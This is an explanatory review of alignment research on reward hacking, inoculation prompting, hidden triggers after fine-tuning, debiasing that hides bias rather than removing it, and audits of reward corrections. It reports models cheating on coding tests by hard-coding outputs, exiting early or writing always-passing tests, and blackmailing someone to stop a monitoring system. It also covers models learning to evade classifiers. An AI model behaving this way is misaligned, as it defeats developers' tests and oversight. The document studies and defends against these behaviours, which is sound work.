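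The experiments are small and artificial. The researchers deliberately built the harmful datasets, and they used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. They argue that the results still matter because real training mixes data from many sources, some of which may contain bad examples that nobody noticed. That is a good reason to expect some conditional misalignment in practice, but we can't estimate how much from these percentages.

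### Inoculation when a model learns to cheat

Reinforcement learning is a more realistic test because the model discovers the bad behaviour itself. In Anthropic's 2025 study, inoculation prompts reduced the broader misalignment that came from reward hacking by 75% to 90%, and the company has since used the method in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the method worked better in that study than in their own experiments because the training was on-policy and included reasoning, and because cheating on a test may be less closely associated with evil than writing insecure code is. Anthropic ran its tests without the training prompt, so the 75% to 90% reduction doesn't measure how the model would behave if that prompt were used again.

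In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the benefit with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution could fail. The model could still pass by exiting the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

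The researchers then looked for broader misconduct, such as blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system. Models that had learned to cheat under ordinary instructions became more misaligned. Models given an inoculation prompt stating that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour "in this case" still cheated, but their misalignment stayed close to the level of models that never learned to cheat.

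Jose and Stastny also tried giving the same reassurance in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents, such as invented articles, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when the researchers argued against it. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than cheating models that had not been trained on the documents. On a combined scale where higher is worse, its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

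The documents changed what the model said about cheating but didn't prevent the harm from learning to cheat. The researchers suspect that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character, and that the documents strengthened this link. A separate test showed that documents could also create a new link. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences gave more answers that judged actions this way after it learned to cheat. These results come from one model and one set of tasks, and a developer could use far more documents.

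Inoculation prompts have not always helped. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tested six prompt variants on a 7-billion-parameter model. They saw no clear benefit, and models trained with inoculation prompts showed the highest misalignment on two tests. But reward hacking caused misalignment only inconsistently in their experiments, so the prompts had less to prevent. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also shows that learning to cheat doesn't always lead to severe misconduct.

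### Keeping the default behaviour in place

An inoculation prompt also may not stop the cheating from spreading to other prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, which also influences its behaviour under other prompts. Training that changes this persona should therefore affect behaviour under many prompts, while training under a very different prompt should have more local effects.

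Researchers trained 120 models, covering four behaviours and 15 system prompts, and measured how far each prompt moved the original model's internal activations from their default. The further a prompt moved them, the more the learned behaviour stayed tied to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other. A behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" tended to appear under almost any prompt.

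This suggests protecting the default directly. The researchers added a KL penalty that applies only to what the model writes without a system prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\text{training prompt}) + w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid \text{default}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid \text{default})\right)$$

Training minimizes this sum. The first term is the usual reinforcement learning loss, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to changes in the model's default behaviour, but not to changes in its behaviour under the training prompt.

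They tested the method on Qwen3-4B, using programming tasks where the model could earn full reward by writing its own test that always passed. The table gives the range of average results across four system prompts, including one that forbade cheating.

| Training | Cheating | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0% | 37–43% |
| No added protection | 42–55% | 43–45% |
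| Inoculation prompt | 23–45% | 38–40% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 39–42% |
| KL penalty on default behaviour | 0–0.2% | 43–45% |

Inoculation reduced cheating only modestly, and its effect varied a lot between runs. Both KL penalties nearly eliminated cheating, but the ordinary one left accuracy close to where it started. The more selective penalty kept most of the accuracy gain, although these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

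Surprisingly, the selective penalty also stopped cheating under the training prompt, where it didn't apply. Zhao, Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the trick at all, so training could not reinforce it. But the trick still earned full reward, and a more capable model, or the same model trained for longer, might eventually find it. The measure of cheating also covered only this trick.

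### Making the trigger harder to reach

If inoculation leaves a trigger, developers might want to know which prompts set it off. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained models on several kinds of bad advice, with an instruction to be malicious. A 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction.

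They then compared many other prompts with the training instruction, both by their text and by the internal activations they produced just before the model answered. Similarity in activations predicted the misconduct better than similarity in text, with a rank correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.67. This may help explain why prompts with an innocent or even opposite meaning can act as triggers, since the model may process them much like the training instruction. However, the correlation doesn't show that this similarity causes the misconduct.

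One way to narrow the trigger is to show the model when not to misbehave. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied data in which most examples combined a useful trait with an unwanted one, such as answers in French written entirely in capitals. They kept the inoculation prompt on those examples and paired a clean set, 5% of the data, with varied ordinary prompts, including some that told the model not to show the unwanted trait. The clean examples were more effective when repeated until they made up a quarter of training.

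This method reduced the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts more than standard inoculation did in all six experiments, and the models on average kept more of the useful trait. It depends on correct labels, because bad examples mislabelled as clean bring the trait back. The models still show the trait when someone explicitly asks for it. Replacing half of the remaining bad answers with clean ones roughly halved the trait under such requests.

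Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, try to make the trigger inaccessible to users. They create a new token, teach the model to associate it with the unwanted trait, and use it in place of an English inoculation prompt. Before release, they delete the token from the model's vocabulary, so no text a user types can produce it.

On their main tests, which mostly involved harmful advice, models trained with the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues gave misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time when the prompt included the English description of the trait. After training with the new token, the rate was at most 8%, and in one case it was 0.1% instead of 32%. But the new token did little to reduce sycophancy or harassment.

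Africa and Holmes say that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. The difference may hardly matter for someone who can only type messages, but it matters more when people can download the model. An automated search that used the weights found odd strings of text that brought back much of the trait in two of the three models.

They also compared their method with one that does aim to delete the trait. It stores what the model learns from bad examples in separate parameters, which are removed before release. Deletion generally left less misconduct but could also remove more useful ability. On a programming task, one model hard-coded answers on request only 2.4% of the time after deletion, compared with 73.7% with the new token, but it wrote correct code for only 32.3% of problems, compared with 62.8%. Deletion is harder when the same examples teach both the skill and the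 misconduct.

Other research suggests that a new token doesn't guarantee a narrow trigger. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a "quarantine" token inside English instructions. Every related prompt the researchers tried increased misalignment, and negated versions of the instruction often still triggered it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) targets the trigger itself. It puts the training instruction back in the prompt and trains the model to answer as it would without that instruction. This should help most with triggers developers already know about.

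### Repairing the task

With all these methods, the model still trains on bad examples or on a task that rewards cheating. If developers can fix the task first, the model has no successful cheating to learn from. Jose and Stastny included this as a control, training some models on a version of their programming tasks with the loopholes closed. Those models did not learn to cheat and scored lower on misalignment than the cheating models.

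Training on a repaired task, one that the model cannot cheat on, is also a useful standard for judging other fixes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared inoculation prompts with penalties for cheating that a detector caught. In its tests on a small model, the best interventions performed about as well as training on the repaired task.

Repairs can be simple. Khalifa and colleagues recommend storing the program that checks an answer where the model can't edit it, and removing cheating solutions from the examples used in earlier training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) found that its coding agents sometimes retrieved a published fix instead of working one out. Its countermeasures included preparing the tasks to prevent such leaks and checking for cheating throughout training. When the flaw is in a learned reward model, there may be no checking program to protect. *IR³* (2026)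 proposes estimating which part of the reward encourages hacking, then training on the rest.

The main difficulty is finding every loophole. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its large collection of tasks before training began. Increasingly capable models still kept finding new loopholes during training, which led to 305 fixes across 114 task repositories. Some widely used public tasks exposed their answers. In one, a model could look up the correct solution in the project's edit history.

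## How can one tell removal from hiding?

Developers can be badly misled if they check any of these fixes in the obvious way, by measuring whether the unwanted feature has become rarer. Research on word embeddings, a much simpler technology than a chatbot, gives an early example.

### When the bias score falls but the bias stays

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. A program learns these points from a large body of text, and words used in similar contexts end up close together. Embeddings also absorb stereotypes: one trained on Google News completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

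In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to measure this bias and a way to remove it. They measured a word's gender bias by how far it lies along the direction from "she" to "he":

$$\text{bias}(w) = \vec{w}\cdot\left(\vec{he} - \vec{she}\right)$$

Their fix estimates a gender direction from ten pairs of words like these. It then removes that direction from every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". In 2018, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues instead trained an embedding to put most of its gender information into the last number of each word's list, which users could then delete. Both methods greatly reduced the bias score.

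In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether the gender associations remained after the fix. They sorted 1,000 of the words that had been most biased before the fix into two clusters, using only how close the words were to each other. They also trained a new classifier on 1,000 words to tell "male" words from "female" ones, and tested it on 4,000 others. Finally, they checked whether a word's original bias still correlated with the share of its neighbours that had originally leaned male.

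| Test | Before 2016 fix | After 2016 fix | Ordinary embedding | 2018 embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| New classifier is correct | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation of original bias with neighbours | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Guessing would score about 50% on the first two tests. Men's names also remained closer to words about careers, maths and science, and women's names to words about family and the arts.

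The fixes changed how words relate to "he" and "she" but left most other relationships alone. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". The similarity of two words is a sum with one term for each dimension, so removing one direction removes one term. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60, and have components of 0.30 and 0.25 along the gender direction. Removing that direction subtracts only 0.30 × 0.25, or 0.075.

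Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program sorting job applications, for example, could learn to favour words that men use more often, even if it never sees an applicant's gender. Their tests don't show that a real program would do this. Some of the recovered information is ordinary meaning rather than stereotype, since the most "female" words included "bra" and "breastfeeding". Even so, the bias score clearly fell much further than the associations it was supposed to represent. The gender direction measures those associations but doesn't cause them.

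Gonen and Goldberg expected a third method, adversarial debiasing, to have the same weakness, but didn't test it. This method trains the embedding against a second network that tries to predict each word's gender bias from its vector. In *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, Kenna (2021) found that it did considerably better than removing the gender direction. Clusters matched the original bias 99.4% of the time before any fix, 88.9% after removal of the gender direction and 66% after adversarial debiasing. The correlation between a word's original bias and that of its neighbours was 0.88 before any fix, 0.69 after removal of the gender direction and 0.43 after adversarial debiasing.

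So a method that targets a flawed measure can still remove much of what the measure is meant to detect. But Kenna's embedding covered only 1,312 words, all from Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, and Kenna didn't repeat the test with a new classifier. The adversarial version also trained for 750 more passes through the text. Without a run that had the extra training but no adversary, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the adversary.

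In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) tried another option, removing more directions, on three widely used embeddings. Removing the main gender direction brought the direct bias score close to zero. Removing more directions mostly damaged the embeddings. It moved words steadily further from their original positions and changed their neighbours, but had an inconsistent effect on the associations between groups of words.

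### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues study the same problem in reward models. They compare two language models, one trained on the original reward and one on a reward corrected for a single feature, such as length. They then check whether the correction changed the true reward or the average of any other unwanted feature.

| True reward | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
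|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation (R0) | Contaminated success (R0-cont) |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op (R3) | Neutral bias substitution (R1) |
| Falls | Overcorrection (R2) | Harmful bias substitution (R1) |

If real emergencies still got quick answers, the manager whose staff switched from "urgent" to "ASAP" achieved a contaminated success. The office has fewer false alarms, but a new kind has appeared, marked "ASAP".

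A separate label, R4, applies when the outcome depends on the audit distribution, which is the fixed set of prompts and responses the developer used to estimate and check the correction.

### Why an audit can't separate these outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection. Their proof uses an example that can be worked by hand.

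Each answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. The true reward is quality. The proxy reward is the sum of all three, and the correction subtracts length, leaving confidence plus quality.

Assume that these features follow a bell curve in the starting model's answers. The formula for the trained model multiplies this curve by exp(reward/β). For a single feature $y$ with reward $cy$, this gives

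$$e^{-y^2/2}\, e^{cy/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-(y - c/\beta)^2/2}$$

The curve keeps its shape, but its centre moves from 0 to $c/\beta$. When features are correlated, rewarding one also moves the others. A reward of 1 for length moves average confidence by $\rho/\beta$ and average quality by $\sigma/\beta$, where $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are their correlations with length. Removing the reward for length reverses both shifts.

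Suppose β = 1 and longer answers tend to be less confident ($\rho = -0.5$) but slightly better ($\sigma = 0.3$), with no correlation between confidence and quality. Under the original reward, average confidence is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and average quality is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. The correction brings both to 1, which raises confidence by 0.5 and lowers quality by 0.3, so this is harmful substitution.

Other starting models give different results with exactly the same reward and correction.

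| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Now suppose the developer audits the correction on a fixed collection of answers from elsewhere. The answers and their scores are the same in all five cases, so any statistic computed from them, such as ranking accuracy or the remaining reliance on length, is also the same. Knowing the true quality of every audited answer doesn't help, because those values don't change either. The outcome depends on what the trained model will write, which the audit doesn't measure.

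### How far the result reaches

The theorem shows that audits can't settle every case, but it doesn't make them useless or establish how often they mislead in practice. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error. The models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance when they selected the best of several answers, and 0.61 when they guided reinforcement learning. These correlations are strong enough to help choose between reward models, but too weak to certify a particular fix.

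The proof also holds only if the audit distribution differs from the starting model's output. If the developer audits the starting model's answers and knows β, they can weight each answer by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the trained model will do. This works poorly when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, because weighting can't recover answers missing from the sample.

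Comparing rankings also misses some changes in scale. A correction can change the scale of the rewards, and so how strongly training optimizes, without changing any rankings. Removing a feature can make scores more spread out. In one of the paper's examples, the reward is half the length plus confidence plus quality, and length has correlations of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with quality. The length term partly cancels the others, so removing it raises the variance of the score from 1.25 to 2. At the same β, optimization on the corrected reward is about 26% stronger relative to the score's spread.

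The choice of audit distribution also affects the correction itself. In a second example, annotators' liking for length follows a curve. When the audit answers have the same average length as the starting model's, the estimated weight on length is 1. When they are 1.5 standard deviations shorter, they fall where the curve slopes downwards, and the estimated weight is about −1.4. Subtracting this negative weight adds a reward for length. The correction lowers true reward by 0.10 with one audit and raises it by 0.14 with the other, though confidence changes in both cases (R4). Simulations with 100,000 preference judgments per run closely matched these predictions.

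### What would be enough evidence?

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can identify the outcome by comparing two models' policy-induced distributions, which are the collections of responses the models produce after optimization. One model is trained on the original reward and the other on the corrected reward. The developer measures both true reward and other unwanted features in their responses.

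This result follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcome classes consist of exactly those two kinds of change. It is useful because it shows which measurements an ordinary audit leaves out. Those measurements take less work than the theory might suggest, because a short training run, or selecting the best of many answers, can approximate the optimized model.

The hardest assumption to meet is that someone has listed the right features. If training moved the pressure from length to flattery and nobody measured flattery, the developer would mistake the substitution for a success or an overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend claiming only that there was no substitution "within the measured panel".

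The developer also needs a sound measure of true reward, which they usually lack. The features must be distinct enough to vary separately, and even simple ones may not be. For instance, a three-word answer can't contain twenty headings, so length and the number of headings are not fully independent.

Another limitation is that the classification uses averages. If a model became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones, its average confidence might not change. The classification also labels each feature as either unwanted or relevant to quality, but length is often both. The method doesn't report a shift towards a relevant feature as substitution, so it may miss some real cases of substitution.

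### Thirty published corrections

To see whether anyone had supplied this evidence, Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None had.

In five of the 30 works, a correction lowered true reward in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another twelve reported better results from the optimized model but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. Three of the twelve reported length, and one of those three also reported refusals. None of the 30 works measured the optimized model's confidence. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the true reward of an optimized model.

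In one of the thirteen, George Wang and colleagues reweighted a reward model's training data to reduce its biases. Accuracy on one set of easy safety comparisons then fell by 44 percentage points, because the reward model had begun to favour short refusals of harmless requests. Without the missing measurements, we can't tell whether this was substitution or whether the correction removed something useful. Nobody trained a language model on the new reward, so we also don't know whether a chatbot would have learned to refuse more.

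The survey doesn't show that these 30 corrections merely hid a bias. Most of the researchers did this work before anyone had proposed this standard, and some of their methods may well have removed the bias they targeted. The standard is also hard to meet. Lamparth and colleagues' own length-penalty experiment, which used only one starting model, does not meet it.

These results and the earlier experiments suggest six tests that a developer can apply to most constraints on form. The tests are roughly in order of priority, because the later ones are hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

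### Measure the outcome and not its form

A developer can start by checking something they care about that the constraint doesn't directly affect. For example, if a penalty applies to written plans to cheat, the developer can use tests that the model can't see or edit to check whether its programs solve the problem.

When a constraint hides a pressure, the measure of form improves much more than the measure of the outcome. In the earlier example of the model that rigs its tests, the penalty nearly eliminated written plans to cheat but cut shortcuts of all kinds by only about a third.

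But the outcome measure may also be a flawed proxy. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues in which a weak AI judge graded answers against a checklist during training. Stronger judges rejected 39% of the newly credited items early in training and 65% by the end. The testing judge should therefore have different instructions from the training judge, and ideally different weaknesses. Using more than one measure of quality also helps, since multiple-choice scores alone would have missed the damage in the length-penalty experiment.

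### Keep a comparison run without the constraint

One can train a second model in the same way but without the constraint. Comparing the two models separates the constraint's effects from those of training itself. The unpenalised runs in the length experiment and the comparable run in Google's analysis served this purpose.

Comparing the constrained model only with the starting model can mislead in either direction. In the test-rigging example, the penalty helped, because the penalised model cheated less often than the model trained without the penalty. But it still cheated more often than the starting model, so that comparison alone would make the penalty look harmful. If a constraint hid the pressure, the targeted behaviour would be less frequent than in the model trained without the constraint, and some other behaviour would be more frequent.

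Two runs can also differ by chance, so a developer needs several runs per setting. Four per setting were too few for a clear conclusion about the milder length penalty. For the largest models, even one extra run may cost too much, and a smaller model may not find the same substitutes.

If quality falls, the run is worth repeating with weaker versions of the constraint. If a weaker version works better than no constraint, the original was too strong. If none does, the constraint may be removing something useful. In the overcorrection row of the worked example, half the correction lowers quality by 0.15 instead of 0.3, and the best choice is no correction.

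### Track features that the constraint doesn't target

Before training, researchers can list the features that might replace the targeted one, then measure them in the responses of both trained models. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Formatting, hedging and refusals are also good candidates.

Features that tend to occur together deserve particular attention. Lamparth and colleagues describe work by Mohammad Beigi and colleagues, who found that a model optimized to exploit a reward model's bias toward length also became more sycophantic, and vice versa. An automated search for odd preferences in the reward model can suggest other features to check, but the developer still has to test whether the trained model has acquired them.

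A rise in an untargeted feature is a warning sign but doesn't prove relocation. The more features a developer tracks, the more will appear to change by chance. With 20 independent features and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Lamparth and colleagues accept extra false alarms to avoid missing real substitution. A real change may also be harmless, or even an improvement, so the outcome measure comes first. The test's main gap is that it misses any feature nobody thought to list.

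### Increase the optimization

A constraint that works under weak optimization may fail under stronger optimization, so the developer should test beyond the strength they plan to use. They can train for longer, lower β, or choose the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples.

If the constraint has removed the behaviour, the results should stay good as optimization increases. If it has only hidden the pressure, a substitute may be rare at first and then spread quickly, like the silent shortcut in the earlier example.

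Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman ran a test of this kind on a correction for sycophancy, as Lamparth and colleagues recount. They had a reward model choose the best of up to 32 answers. With one original reward model, sycophancy rose as the number of answers grew, but with the corrected version it fell. This is encouraging evidence about sycophancy itself, but they didn't report the quality of the chosen answers or track other features, so the test can't rule out substitution.

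Choosing from samples takes little compute, but it can only find behaviour that the starting model already produces. A shortcut with a probability of 0.001 appears in only about 6% of sets of 64 answers. Full training can gradually build up a behaviour that starts out rare, which selection can't do. The developer should also compare the spread of reward scores before and after the correction, since a change in scale could accidentally make optimization weaker or stronger. Repeating the test with a starting model from a different family would help too, because the worked example shows that the outcome can depend on the starting model alone.

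### Vary the prompt's format and context

The tests so far can all give misleadingly good results if every prompt looks alike. A model may behave well in chat but badly when it works as an agent, or when a prompt resembles its old training data, as with the Python-format cue. The developer should therefore vary the system prompt, topic, language and answer format, using formats from the training data where possible. If the developer used a special instruction during training, they should restore it in some tests.

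The sign of a hidden problem is a low rate of unwanted behavior on standard prompts and a much higher rate on a particular kind of prompt. To check that the format alone isn't responsible for the difference, the developer should give the same prompts to a model that never had the harmful training.

A clean test result covers only the kinds of prompt tested. If a model doesn't misbehave in any of 2,400 independent answers, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehavior on similar prompts is below about 0.13%. But that bound doesn't apply to formats the test left out, and a test can easily miss an unusual trigger.

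### Use a fresh reader or classifier

Finally, the developer can try to detect the unwanted feature with a tool that played no part in the fix. Gonen and Goldberg's new classifier is an example. For a language model, the developer could train a classifier on the model's responses or internal activations, or ask people who haven't seen its earlier outputs to read the responses. A partner that trained alongside the model is a poor choice, since the two may have developed private meanings.

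If the original detector finds nothing after the fix but a newly trained detector can still identify which responses came from cheating, the fix probably changed the signs that the original detector relied on and left others in place. To train the new detector, the developer needs reliable labels, which have to come from the outcome measure and not from the original detector.

If a fresh classifier succeeds, the information is still present in the responses, but this doesn't show that the model acts on it. If the classifier fails, it may be too weak, or the responses may contain no trace of the behaviour. If the developer uses the classifier's results to train the model again, the model may learn to evade it, and the next test will need a new classifier.
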